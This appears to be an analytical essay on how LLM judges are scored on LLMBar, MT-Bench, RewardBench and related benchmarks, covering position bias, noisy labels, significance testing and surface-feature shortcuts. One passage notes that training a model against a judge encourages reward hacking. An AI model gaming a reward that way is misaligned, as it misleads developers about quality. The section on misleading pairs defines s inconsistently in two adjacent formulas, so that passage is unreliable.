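Counting ties as errors can make a sensible procedure look harmful. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) ran five judges on 200 LLMBar pairs, first with the answers in one order and then in both orders, recording a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. No LLMBar pair has a tie as its gold label, so each of these ties counted as an error. Accuracy fell from 83.5% to 76.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 73.4% to 62.3% for GPT-4o and from 66.5% to 60.0% for Llama 3.3 70B. Soumik concludes that swapping the order significantly hurts judges on adversarial data and advises against it there.

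I don't think

 the scores support that advice. Under this rule a pair counts as right only if both verdicts are right, and that can't happen more often than the first verdict being right, apart from small random variation between runs. The drop is the same arithmetic that turned 75% into 60% in the worked example, and it would appear in any judge that is sensitive to order. On MT-Bench, where 24% of the gold labels in Soumik's sample were ties, the same procedure raised the scores of all five judges, by up to 4.7 points.

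The size of the drop still shows how many right verdicts depended on the order. Soumik also gave the judges pairs of identical answers, and no judge favoured one position by more than 4 points. GPT-4o nevertheless lost 11 points on LLMBar when it had to be right in both orders. A test with identical answers would miss a judge that favours the first answer on some pairs and the second on others, because these preferences cancel out on average even though many individual verdicts are unstable.

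Some replies contain no machine-readable verdict. Li's software looked for a verdict in a fixed format, then tried three looser patterns, and recorded the verdict as missing if all of them failed. Most judges had few missing verdicts, but one copy of Llama 3.1 8B gave a readable verdict on only 227 of the 419 pairs, even after a change of prompt. If it were right on a hypothetical 70% of those 227, its score would be 70% if the missing verdicts were left out, 61% if each earned half a point, and 38% if they counted as wrong.

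Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, exclude unreadable verdicts when calculating accuracy and recommend that papers report how many verdicts were readable. In their experiment with debating judges, the software instead recorded a vote for answer A whenever it could not read the first verdict, which adds a position bias that doesn't come from the judge. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) avoids most of the problem by having its five judges reply with a single letter and reading off the probabilities each one assigns to A and B. This always yields a verdict, but the judge cannot write out its reasons first.

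### How much a difference means

The Manual subset has only 46 pairs. GPT-4 scored 75.0% on it, judging 32 pairs correctly in both orders, five in only one order and nine in neither. If we treat these pairs as a random sample of all the pairs that could be written this way, the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 87%. GPTOut has 47 pairs and gives an interval of similar width. Scores of 70% on one of these subsets and 80% on the other therefore don't show that either kind of pair is harder for a judge. On the whole adversarial set, GPT-4 scored 73.1%, with an interval of about five points either way.

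The 838 verdicts on LLMBar come from 419 pairs, each judged in both orders. A judge that misunderstands an instruction will often do so in both orders, so treating the verdicts as independent would make the interval too narrow.

Two judges can be compared more precisely on the same pairs, because pairs that both get right or both get wrong give no evidence of which judge is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the pairs that exactly one judge gets right. If the judges were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that is right on any of these pairs.

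Two judges' scores on the same pairs don't show how strong the evidence is that one judge is better. That also depends on how many pairs each judge alone gets right. Suppose two judges score 80% and 70% on the same 100 pairs. If the first alone is right on 12 pairs and the second alone on 2, equally good judges would produce a split at least this uneven only about 1% of the time. If the counts are 25 and 15, equally good judges would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time.

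### The first results, from 2023

The table gives the plain-prompt results of Zeng and colleagues. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and agreement using the formula above. All the models are long out of date.

| Base model | Natural accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Adversarial agreement | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.5% | 73.1% | 89.0% | 68% | 21% |
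| PaLM 2 | 82.0% | 60.7% | 75.5% | 48% | 27% |
| Falcon-180B | 76.0% | 47.6% | 39.7% | 17% | 22% |
| ChatGPT, March version | 82.5% | 39.0% | 47.7% | 13% | 35% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 77.0% | 32.6% | 75.3% | 20% | 55% |
| ChatGPT, June version | 79.0% | 32.0% | 53.9% | 9% | 45% |

On the natural pairs, the five weaker judges all score between 76% and 82.5%, so someone choosing among them might reasonably have taken the cheapest. On the adversarial pairs, they range from 32.0% to 60.7%. PaLM 2 and the March version of ChatGPT differ by half a point on the natural pairs and by almost 22 points on the adversarial pairs. Filtering the adversarial pairs with ChatGPT judges exaggerates ChatGPT's part in this wider spread, but it can't directly explain the difference between PaLM 2 and LLaMA-2-70B.

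GPT-4 did best, but it still chose the wrong answer in both orders on about a fifth of the adversarial pairs. It had most trouble with Neighbor, where the wrong answer is a good answer to a similar question. GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers in GPTOut but showed no sign of benefiting from this. It scored the same there as on GPTInst, whereas ChatGPT and LLaMA-2-70B both did better on GPTOut than on any other adversarial subset. This is weak evidence, because a small advantage could easily have gone unnoticed with only 47 pairs in GPTOut.

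Zeng and colleagues also tested three models trained on preference data. Two were reward models from AlpacaFarm, one trained on human preferences and the other on preferences simulated by language models. These score each answer by itself, so the order of the answers can't affect them and they have no positional agreement rate. The third, SteamSHP, compares two answers directly. The three models scored 38.0%, 31.1% and 31.1% on the adversarial set, and between 63.5% and 70.0% on the natural one. A developer who used one of them as the reward in training would have rewarded the wrong answer on about two-thirds of pairs like the adversarial ones.

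### Far below 50% and close to it

A judge that guessed at random on every adversarial pair, in both orders, would score between about 46% and 54% in 95% of runs, and would almost never score as low as 32%. To score that low, a judge must detect some difference between the answers that leads it to choose the wrong one. The ChatGPT filter explains part of ChatGPT's low score, but the three preference-trained models, which were not used in the filtering, did about as badly.

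Scores near 50% are harder to interpret, because a judge that gives the same verdict in both orders but is right on only half the pairs would score 50%, and so would one that rates every pair a tie. Falcon's 47.6% is within the range for guessing, but its verdict stayed the same on only 39.7% of the pairs when the answers swapped places, which is lower agreement than guessing would give. Its accuracy is higher than LLaMA-2-70B's only because its errors are less consistent. With a prompt that required reasons first, Falcon's agreement across LLMBar fell to 12%, and Zeng and colleagues left Falcon out of their main comparison.

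The base-9 addition pairs show how misleading accuracy alone can be. In these pairs, the wrong answer carries as in base 10. With the plain prompt and some added rules, GPT-4 scored 21.3% with an agreement of 72.2%, and ChatGPT scored 50.0% with an agreement of 0%. ChatGPT had the higher accuracy even though its choice stayed with the position. GPT-4 evidently responded to the working and chose the answer that would be correct in base 10, an error that is easier to diagnose and perhaps to correct.

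Li gives a mathematical version of this point. Suppose that several judges vote on a pair and that their errors are independent. The best way to combine the votes is to give each judge a weight that depends on its accuracy p:

weight = log(p / (1 − p))

A judge with 70% accuracy gets a weight of 0.85, and one with 30% accuracy gets −0.85. The second judge's vote counts just as much, but in favour of the answer it rejected. A judge with 50% accuracy gets a weight of zero, because its vote carries no information.

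Reversing ChatGPT's verdicts would not have fixed it, because it was right on 79% of the natural pairs and reversal would have cut that to 21%. Reversal helps only on pairs where the polish is known to be misleading, and a developer who knew that in advance would have little need for the judge.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use LLMBar but rarely score it the way Zeng and colleagues did. The next table compares recent results from three papers with GPT-4's 2023 score, calculated on the same pairs where possible. The prompts differ, so only large gaps are informative.

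| Judge | Score | Pairs | Prompt and scoring | GPT-4 in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 90.0% | All 419 | One fixed prompt; readable verdicts only | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.8% | All 419 | As above | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.3% | All 419 | As above | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 200 | Short prompt, verdict with reasons; one order, ties wrong | Unknown |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 200 | As above | Unknown |
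| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 200 | As above | Unknown |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 199 | As above | Unknown |
| Qwen3-14B, trained as a judge | 70.2% | 319 adversarial | Verdict only; mean of four subsets, both orders | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained as a judge | 65.0% | 319 adversarial | As above | 73.1% |

Yang and colleagues report the highest score, 90.0%, for GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. The width of its 95% interval (86.8% to 92.5%) is consistent with one verdict per pair, not an average over two orders. The score includes the natural pairs, so it shouldn't be compared with GPT-4's 73.1%. If all of GLM-5.1's verdicts were readable, it got about 377 pairs right. Only 100 pairs are natural, so these must include at least 277 of the 319 adversarial pairs, or 87%. The corresponding figure for GPT-4 in 2023 is 71.2%, so the improvement is large even using this minimum.

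Within the Qwen3 family, accuracy rose from 46.3% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters to 61.7% at 4 billion and 67.8% at 32 billion. Yang and colleagues applied McNemar's test to each step up in size, and to each new release in a series of models from the company MiniMax, for a total of 18 tests across three datasets. Because one of so many tests could easily look significant by luck, they used Holm's correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/18, the next below 0.05/17, and so on until one fails. On LLMBar, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters passed. None of the MiniMax releases was significantly better than the one before, even without the correction.

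Yang and colleagues also tested whether the verdicts changed when the answers were swapped or padded. Swapping the answers changed 32% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts and between 11.7% and 14.7% of those of the MiniMax models. When answers were padded with a fixed piece of harmless filler, the measured bias was 54.7% for Qwen3-1.7B and about 13% for MiniMax. Across eight judges, the more accurate ones changed fewer verdicts after a swap (correlation −0.96). Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because each change includes one wrong verdict. A judge that is right 90% of the time over both orders can therefore change its verdict on at most 20% of pairs, while a judge at 50% could change it on all of them. Asking in both orders, the best-known remedy for position bias, is clearly still useful, since a fairly strong judge from 2026 changes about one verdict in seven.

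Soumik's results, from April to June 2025, are the most recent here for models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Soumik describes all 419 LLMBar pairs as adversarial, although 100 of them are natural, so the 200 pairs may include both kinds. The mix could affect scores considerably, since GPT-4 scored 93.5% on natural pairs and about 71% on adversarial ones in 2023. The judges could also answer "tie", which always earned no point. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 74.0% to 87.0% with a prompt that demanded step-by-step analysis. On MT-Bench, the same change reduced its ties from 24% to 4% of verdicts, so some of the gain on LLMBar may have come from fewer ties rather than better discrimination.

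The two trained judges at the bottom of the table come from *VERA* (Xu, Razak and colleagues, 2026), which kept the original scoring rule. The paper's best results came from its method for updating a judge with newly checked verdicts. Qwen3-14B with ordinary fine-tuning on judging data scored only 55.0%, slightly below the 56.1% of the smaller Qwen3-8B. Li reports even lower scores over all 419 pairs for two older small models, Gemma 2 9B (41%) and Mistral 7B (45%).

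### How much room is left

Small judges still have plenty of room to improve on LLMBar. The Qwen3 models in the table score below GPT-4's 2023 level. A low score is a useful warning to a team that can only afford a small judge for training.

AI judges may already contain some of the information they need to choose the right answer. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) examined 50 judges on LLMBar with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its reply. The researchers trained the probe on 49 judges and applied it to the remaining one. On average, it agreed with the human labels 7.7 points more often than that judge's own verdicts did, and it beat the verdicts of 78% of the judges. It brought no gain on two other benchmarks, JudgeBench and RewardBench 2. A probe trained on LLMBar and applied directly to RewardBench 2 did 29 points worse, which suggests that it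 had partly learned features specific to LLMBar's pairs. The 7.7-point gain therefore probably overestimates how much information the judges contain but don't use in their verdicts.

The best judges have little room left to improve on LLMBar. If wrong and arbitrary labels limit even a perfect judge to between 95% and 98%, GLM-5.1 could get at most 21 to 34 more pairs right. LLMBar scores for the newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models are hard to find. Those models are far more capable than the ones Soumik tested in early 2025, so they may well be near the limit already, but that is a guess until someone tests them under the original rule.

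Under McNemar's test, a lead of five pairs out of 419 can't be significant at the usual 5% level, even if the other judge is never right on a pair the leader gets wrong. A lead of eight pairs, or about two points, is significant if the leader alone is right on eight pairs and the other judge alone on none, but not if the counts are 12 and 4. When two judges both score in the nineties, reading the pairs on which they disagree would be more informative than comparing their scores. There would be a few dozen at most, and the label is probably wrong in some of them.

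## Why high scores on older judge benchmarks can overstate a judge

The judges whose scores differed widely on LLMBar in 2023 had scored similarly on earlier benchmarks. This can happen because the better answer in an ordinary pair usually looks better too, and because many of the earlier benchmarks' labels are unreliable, which narrows the gap between the scores of good and bad judges.

### A worked example

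Suppose the right answer looks better in 85% of a benchmark's pairs. A judge that always picks the better-looking answer would score 85%. A judge that reads the instruction but makes occasional mistakes might score 90%, only five points higher.

Now suppose that 20% of the labels are wrong, at random. A judge matches the label if both are right or both are wrong. For a judge with true accuracy a and a share f of wrong labels:

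measured accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f = f + (1 − 2f)a

The surface-only judge now scores 71% and the careful one 74%. The right-hand side shows that random label errors multiply every gap between judges by 1 − 2f, here 0.6. On a test of 200 pairs, the 3-point gap is smaller than the standard error of each score, which is the typical error from chance in which pairs were sampled and is slightly more than 3 points. Running both judges on the same pairs barely helps here, because the standard error of the difference is 3.3 points if their mistakes are independent. The test would need about 330 pairs with perfect labels, or more than 900 with the noisy ones, for a gap of the expected size to reach significance at the usual 5% level.

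On pairs where the wrong answer always looks better, the same two judges score 0% and 90%. With a fifth of the labels wrong, they would score 20% and 74%, which is still a gap of 54 points. Perfect labels on the ordinary pairs would give a gap of only five points, so in this example the choice of pairs matters far more than the quality of the labels.

Random errors are also the least harmful kind. Polish can mislead human labellers too, and their wrong labels then favour the surface-only judge. Suppose people mislabel a third of the pairs in which the wrong answer looks better, or 5% of the whole collection, and no others. The surface-only judge's score rises to 90% and the careful judge's falls to 86%, so the benchmark ranks the worse judge first.

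### How reliable the older labels are

For AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues compared individual crowdworkers' choices with the majority vote of three others. The two matched 66% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. The team had screened 34 applicants and kept 16, each of whom agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of the choices in a qualifying test.

The number of wrong labels this implies depends on why people disagreed. If every pair has a better answer and each worker is equally likely to find it, they must find it about 74% of the time, so a single vote is wrong on about one pair in four. At the other extreme, about two-thirds of the pairs could be toss-ups with arbitrary labels, while everyone agrees on the rest. A perfect judge would then match only 66% of all labels. The main preference set has 10,000 pairs and cost $3,000, which pays for one vote per pair at the stated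 rate of $300 per thousand. A perfect judge would therefore score between 66% and 74% on it, depending on the reason for the disagreement.

On MT-Bench, human agreement was 63% with ties counted, where guessing would give 33%, and 81% without them. By the same reasoning as before, the 81% figure would mean that each voter was right about 89% of the time, roughly half the noise in the worked example. But excluding ties also excludes many of the pairs that people found hardest. When a voter disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the voter GPT-4's judgement. Voters called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%, which also suggests that the votes were not firm. Some of those willing to change had presumably noticed a mistake, while others may have been persuaded by a fluent argument.

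For FairEval, Wang and colleagues report an average human accuracy of 71.7%. The three researchers who labelled its 80 questions scored 68.8%, 76.3% and 70.0% against the majority verdict. That majority includes the vote of the person being scored, which raises all three scores. Three people choosing at random between win, tie and loss would average about 56% on this measure, even if every question on which all three differed counted as a miss. The three human figures can't be compared directly with one another, but each is low enough that many labels could be wrong or arbitrary.

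Some evidence suggests that the errors tend to favour surface features such as length and lists. Dubois and colleagues found that people preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and answers with lists 69% of the time. A rule that always picks the longer answer would therefore agree with people on about 62% of pairs. The team's pool of 13 prompted judges agreed with the human majority on 65%. The two figures are measured slightly differently, but the gap is small for judges that read the whole text. Researchers run a more thorough version of this check by training predictors on public labels using only surface features.

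Longer answers are sometimes better, so the 62% does not measure human error, though one result suggests that some of it is error. Dubois and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the human preferences, and crowdworkers preferred its answers to those of a fixed reference model 55.1% of the time, compared with 52.9% for ChatGPT. The difference is within the margin of error, but even matching ChatGPT would be surprising for such a small model. Dubois and colleagues think length explains the result, since they had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. A judge that was not swayed by the extra length would have lost points for disagreeing with these votes.

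### Scores that bunch together and then spread out

Zeng and colleagues ran the same eight judges on FairEval, LLMEval², MT-Bench and their own adversarial pairs. Each judge paired one of four base models (ChatGPT, LLaMA-2-70B, PaLM 2 or GPT-4) with a plain or an elaborate prompt. To make the comparison fair, the researchers removed all ties, dropped LLMEval² items whose instructions were empty or not in English, and used the majority vote as the label on MT-Bench. They drew 200 pairs at random from each of the two larger collections. The eight judges performed similarly on all three older sets, but their scores on the adversarial pairs ranged from 32.0% to 82.8%.

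Part of that range comes from the ChatGPT filter, and 200 pairs are too few to detect a real difference of four or five points. The hand-checked natural pairs in LLMBar give a cleaner comparison. PaLM 2 and LLaMA-2-70B, neither of which took part in the filtering, differ by 5 points on these pairs and by 28 on the adversarial pairs, so better labels alone did little to separate them. GPT-4, a much stronger judge, still scored more than ten points above the other base models on the natural pairs.

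Zheng and colleagues also compared three judges with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. When both the judge and the person picked a winner, GPT-4 agreed with people 87% of the time, Claude-v1 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. Despite these similar scores, GPT-4 resisted the repetitive list attack far better than the other two. The Arena scores were close partly because they left out ties and verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped, so the weaker judges weren't penalized for many pairs they couldn't decide. With those pairs counted as ties, agreement was 64% for GPT-4, 54% for GPT-3.5 and 53% for Claude-v1.

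A judge's score also depends on which models wrote the answers. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% when the two models were evenly matched to nearly 100% when one was far stronger. Any judge that can tell a fluent answer from a broken one will therefore score high on a benchmark that often pairs a strong model with a weak one.

Recent models still score close together on MT-Bench. *Reliability without Validity* tested 21 judges, from small models such as Qwen 3 8B to the leading systems of early 2026, and their agreement with MT-Bench's human labels, excluding ties, ranged only from 78.8% to 85.1%. The same judges ranged from 64.5% to 96.4% on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Pro are less than a point apart on MT-Bench but 30 points apart on JudgeBench. JudgeBench includes mathematics and coding, so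 its wider spread partly reflects which models can solve the problems. The comparison is therefore good evidence that MT-Bench misses large differences in ability, but weaker evidence that it misses them because of surface quality.

Yang and colleagues provide perhaps the starkest case, because their two judges come from the same model family and used the same prompt. On the PandaLM test set, Qwen3-1.7B scored 77.9% and Qwen3-32B scored 76.9%. A team choosing by that benchmark would have no reason to pay for a model almost twenty times the size. But the larger model led by more than 21 points on LLMBar, and by 6.3 points (68.8% to 62.5%) on a sample of 1,997 pairs from Chatbot Arena.

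Noisy labels can't easily explain the PandaLM result. Yang and colleagues measured agreement there with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The human annotators reached 0.920 with one another, while the best judge reached 0.753. Another judge, MiniMax-M2.7, scored 85.7%, so the two Qwen models also had room to improve. The surface explanation fits better, because models of roughly 7 billion parameters wrote all the PandaLM answers, and many of their failures may be visible without close reading. This is still a guess, since Yang and colleagues did not test it.

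Some evidence counts against the simplest surface explanation, that judges just reward length. *Reliability without Validity* found almost no correlation on MT-Bench between the difference in the two answers' lengths and the judge's verdict (at most 0.0103 for any of the 21 judges). If that is right, length does little to explain current MT-Bench scores. Other surface cues may still explain them, and one recent study measured such a cue separately from length.

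### When misleading pairs make up half the test

The study concerns judges that see an image as well as text. In one example, someone asks for the name of the park in a photograph. The right answer is that the picture doesn't show the name. The wrong answer invents one and claims it is carved on a bench. The judge chose the wrong answer, although the same model, when asked the question directly, replied that the image gave no clue.

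In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) trace such errors to informativeness, meaning how much an answer adds to a minimal reply through facts, explanations or examples. To measure its effect, they had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair without showing it the image. Its choices matched those of human annotators on more than 90% of a sample. The researchers then split the pairs by whether the more informative answer was the right one.

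In the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs. The table gives five judges' accuracy on these misleading pairs and on the rest. The last column averages the two accuracies, giving the score each judge would get if misleading pairs made up half the test.

| Judge | Original mix | More informative answer is right | More informative answer is wrong | Half and half |
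|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 79.9% | 39.3% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% | 55.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4% | 80.4% | 33.3% | 56.9% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3% | 82.2% | 29.3% | 55.8% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.2% | 68.6% | 39.1% | 53.9% |

When Zou and colleagues removed pairs at random until the mix was even, accuracy fell to around 55%, in line with the last column. The overall score is a weighted average, with s for the share of misleading pairs:

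accuracy = (1 − s) · H + s · M

A judge's overall accuracy is sH + (1 − s)M, where s is the share of pairs in which the correct answer looks better, H is the judge's accuracy on those pairs, and M is its accuracy on pairs in which the wrong answer looks better. For GPT-4o on the original mix, this gives 0.68 × 85.3 + 0.32 × 26.3 = 66.4, which matches its published score apart from rounding. With an even split, the same judge would score about 56%. The mix also affects the ranking. Phi-4-multimodal is clearly the worst of the five on the original benchmark but almost level with the best on the misleading pairs.

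Deleting the images gives even more direct evidence that the original score overstates these judges. GPT-4o scored 66.5% with the images and 65.5% without them, so it could hardly have been checking the answers against the images on most pairs.

Zou and colleagues also separated informativeness from length. They had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer with repetition and wordy phrasing, adding no new information, until the two answers were within five words in length. GPT-4o's gap between H and M shrank from 59.0 points to 44.6, so most of the effect remained. A judge that passes a test for length bias can therefore still favour the answer that only appears to offer more.

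The value of M may be somewhat too low. A pair counts as misleading when the human label favors the less informative answer, which can happen because the label is wrong. Label errors are therefore concentrated in the misleading group, as they are under adversarial filtering. Zou and colleagues found many such errors in the benchmarks they used and corrected them by hand before the tests, but any they missed would make the judges look worse than they are. Missed errors can't explain the result with deleted images, because that result doesn't depend on how the pairs were divided.

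### The case for ordinary pairs

The older collections are still useful to people who use a judge to rank chat models. These people want to know how the judge does on real user requests, which the older collections resemble much more closely than LLMBar does. Dubois and colleagues assembled their 805 test instructions to resemble requests to a public demo. When they scored the same models on 200 real requests from the demo, the win rates on the two sets were almost perfectly correlated (r² = 0.97). On pairs like these, surface quality is useful evidence for a judge.

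In fact, following the surface can be the best policy for a fallible judge. Take a judge whose own reading of the instruction picks the right answer 80% of the time, in a collection where the surface points the right way in 85% of pairs, and suppose the two go wrong independently. When they conflict, the judge's reading is right only 41% of the time:

(0.80 × 0.15) / (0.80 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.85) = 0.41

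The judge should therefore choose the better-looking answer when its own reading disagrees, which raises its accuracy from 80% to 85%. The same policy would give it 0% on pairs where the wrong answer always looks better, so a sensible judge that is well adapted to ordinary pairs can get a terrible adversarial score. But if the judge's own reading were 90% accurate, that reading would be right in 61% of the conflicts, and the judge should stop deferring to appearance.

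A developer may also want to predict human preference itself. Zheng and colleagues call it a direct measure of how useful a chatbot is in open-ended conversation, and they recommend preference benchmarks as a supplement to tests of ability. If most users prefer a warmer or fuller answer, a judge that picks that answer is correct for this purpose. Disagreement between people is then partly information about how tastes vary. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) offers some support for this among judges. When its researchers gave judges criteria grounded in knowledge of the field, agreement rose by 22% in education and 27% in academic tasks, but it fell in subjective areas, where the researchers think more than one view is reasonable.

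Random errors in individual labels also matter less for ranking models than for ranking judges, because they cancel out over hundreds of comparisons. Dubois and colleagues' simulated judges matched the human majority on only 65% of pairs. But when those judges replaced people in both training and evaluation, the training methods ranked in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.98).

The main weakness of the argument from rankings is that shared biases do not cancel out. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, three leading judges scored 32 models' answers to 100 tasks. Their rankings of the models correlated at 0.99, but their scores for individual answers correlated at only 0.72, and they were least consistent about the best answers. Merely giving the judges the same rubric structure recovered 62% of their total agreement. The researchers conclude that the judges rely on the same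 surface features while writing sophisticated critiques. If so, near-perfect agreement on a ranking shows that the judges share a standard, which might be the wrong one.

An adversarial score doesn't measure how often misleading pairs occur, so it can't by itself predict a judge's overall accuracy. Suppose a judge is right on 85% of pairs where the surface helps and 30% where it misleads. If 2% of the pairs it sees are misleading, its overall accuracy is about one point below 85%, but if half are misleading, it is more than 27 points below. The 319 adversarial pairs in LLMBar can be used to estimate a judge's accuracy on misleading pairs, but not how common those pairs are. The ChatGPT filter probably makes that estimate too low for everyday misleading pairs.

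### What each score can support

A judge's score on ordinary pairs helps predict how often it will agree with similar people about similar answers. It doesn't show that the judge reads the instructions, and a lead of a few points over another judge may disappear or reverse on a different mix of pairs. A score on adversarial pairs is evidence of whether a judge can choose correctly when the wrong answer looks better, and it can be used to rank judges on that ability. It doesn't predict how often the judge will make errors in use or agree with users.

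Choosing between two judges can require an estimate of s, the share of pairs in which the wrong answer looks better, as well as the judges' scores. Suppose judge X is right on 40% of these misleading pairs and 88% of the rest, while judge Y is right on 80% and 84%. X is better overall when s is below 4/44, or about 9%, and Y is better when s is above that. A team could estimate s by checking a random sample of its own pairs by hand. If 18 of 200 pairs were misleading, the 95% interval for s would run from about 6% to 14%, which doesn't settle the choice. A count of 2 or 60 would settle it.

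This estimate holds only while the answers come from the same source. Training a model against the judge encourages reward hacking, so the share of misleading pairs is likely to rise. Judge X might be better for comparing finished models once but worse for supplying rewards over thousands of training steps.

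## Checking the benchmark for shortcuts

On ordinary pairs, a judge can score well by picking the better-looking answer without reading the instruction. Adversarial pairs prevent this but can create the opposite shortcut. If the wrong answer is nearly always longer or more polished, a judge can score well by picking the plainer one. In the Catalonia pair, for example, choosing the shorter answer gives the right verdict.

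On a test where the plainer answer tends to be correct, a judge that has never seen the labels may still favour plain answers, either by chance or because a developer accidentally steered it that way. Someone who tries twenty prompts on LLMBar and keeps the one with the best score may only have found the prompt that makes the judge favour short answers. Some judge prompts contain a rule against saying more than the instruction asked for, which could have this effect.

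### Signs of the reversed shortcut

Some published scores suggest that the risk is real. Zeng and colleagues found that SteamSHP, a small preference model that compares two answers directly, was right on only 23.1% of the Neighbor pairs. Always picking the answer SteamSHP rejected would score 76.9% on those pairs, well above the 64.2% that GPT-4 scored with the plain prompt. Over all 319 adversarial pairs, this strategy would score 71.8%, compared with 71.2% for GPT-4. SteamSHP reads the instruction, so reversing its choices is not a pure surface rule, but it is clearly not good judgement either, since it would be right on only 36.5% of the natural pairs.

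*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced RewardBench, reports scores on two sets of chat pairs. The hard set has 456 pairs, 419 of them from LLMBar. The easier set has 358, most of which set a strong model's answer against a weak one's. Claude 3 Opus scored 94.7% on the easier pairs and 60.3% on the hard ones. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, which has only half a billion parameters, scored 35.5% on the easier pairs and 62.9% on the hard ones. A preference for plainer answers would explain both of Qwen's scores. It is hard to believe that such a small model judges subtle cases better than Claude 3 Opus when it fails on obvious ones.

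Lambert and colleagues scored each answer by how much the Qwen model's preference training had raised that answer's probability relative to a reference model. They didn't prompt the model to act as a judge. They note that Qwen's developers don't say which reference model they used, so the odd preference may be an artefact of the calculation. Even so, it scored higher than Claude's.

Adding the natural pairs to the total gives little protection against shortcuts, because only 100 of the 419 pairs are natural. A rule that got every adversarial pair right and every natural pair wrong would score 76.1% (319/419), close to GPT-4's pooled score of 76.5% in 2023. If the two sets get equal weight, the rule scores only 50%, while GPT-4 scores about 82%.

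### Baselines that ignore the instruction

The simplest check is to score two rules, "always pick the shorter answer" and "always pick the longer answer". If pairs of equal length count as half right, the two scores add up to 100%, and a score far from 50% is a warning. Zeng and colleagues report neither score for LLMBar, but anyone can easily calculate both from the public data by counting the words in each answer and checking how often the answer labelled correct is shorter.

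It is best to do this separately for each subset, since the four methods of producing wrong answers may favour different lengths. In Neighbor, a small model's answer is paired with a fuller one from a stronger source, so the shorter answer may often be right. In GPTOut, the wrong answer may be the shorter one, as in the "Nickname" joke. Pooling the subsets could hide two strong patterns that cancel out. Chance also affects scores more on small subsets. A rule unrelated to the labels will usually score between 44% and 56% on the 319 adversarial pairs, but between 36% and 64% on the 46 Manual pairs.

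Length is only one cue, so the next check is to train a surface-only predictor, a simple classifier that sees features such as length, punctuation and line breaks but not the instruction. For answers a and b, with f(a) and f(b) as their lists of surface counts, a suitable model is:

P(a is better) = σ(w · (f(a) − f(b)))

As before, σ is the curve that rises from 0 to 1, and w holds one weight for each feature. Training finds the weights that best reproduce the gold labels. If plain answers tend to be right, the weight on length is negative, so nobody has to guess the direction of the bias. Swapping the answers reverses the prediction, so the order in which the file lists them can't improve the predictor's accuracy.

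The predictor must be tested on pairs it hasn't seen. The usual method is to divide the pairs into five groups, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been tested on. Pairs that share an instruction should stay in the same group. With only 319 adversarial pairs, the predictor should use only a handful of features, because with thousands it would mostly fit chance patterns in the training pairs.

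One can find out what scores chance alone would produce by shuffling the labels at random, retraining the predictor, and repeating this many times. The real score should be called a leak only if it beats at least 95% of the shuffled scores. The shuffled scores should average about 50%. A much higher average probably means there is an error in the procedure, such as the same pair appearing in both training and test data.

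The last step is to compare the predictor with people. Suppose the best predictor using only surface features scored 80% on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. The experts' agreement suggests that people would score about 97%, so a judge could gain about 17 points over the predictor by reading the answers. The best judge of 2023 scored 82.8%, a gain of less than three points. If the predictor scored 55%, the same judge's result would be much more impressive.

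### An audit of public benchmarks

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, call this remaining room validation power:

validation power = human ceiling − best surface-only score

If a rule that looks only at surface features agrees with the labels about as often as people do, then even a judge's high agreement with the labels doesn't show that it can assess instruction following. This can happen even when the labels are all correct. For example, if the good answers in a set are always longer, a judge can get a perfect score by picking the longer answer every time.

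Chen and colleagues measured the surface-only part of this formula on five public sets with a fixed set of three predictors. The first uses only the length of an answer, the second uses ten measures, including punctuation, digits, line breaks and hedging words such as "may" and "suggests", and the third uses short sequences of characters. They trained and tested each predictor on separate groups of examples and compared its results with those from shuffled labels. They left its settings untuned so that the result would not depend on how much effort they put into tuning.

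Four of the sets contain pairs. The table gives the accuracy of the surface-only predictors on these sets, where guessing would score 50%. It also compares the predictors' Cohen's kappa when they are given both answers together and when they are given one at a time.

| Set | Pairs | Accuracy, both answers | Kappa, both answers | Kappa, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, human votes | 2,575 | 67.4% | 0.348 | 0.300 |
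| RewardBench | 2,985 | 62.4% | 0.249 | 0.303 |
| RewardBench 2 | 5,926 | 62.4% | 0.248 | 0.200 |
| RM-Bench | 3,981 | 54.7% | 0.095 | 0.221 |

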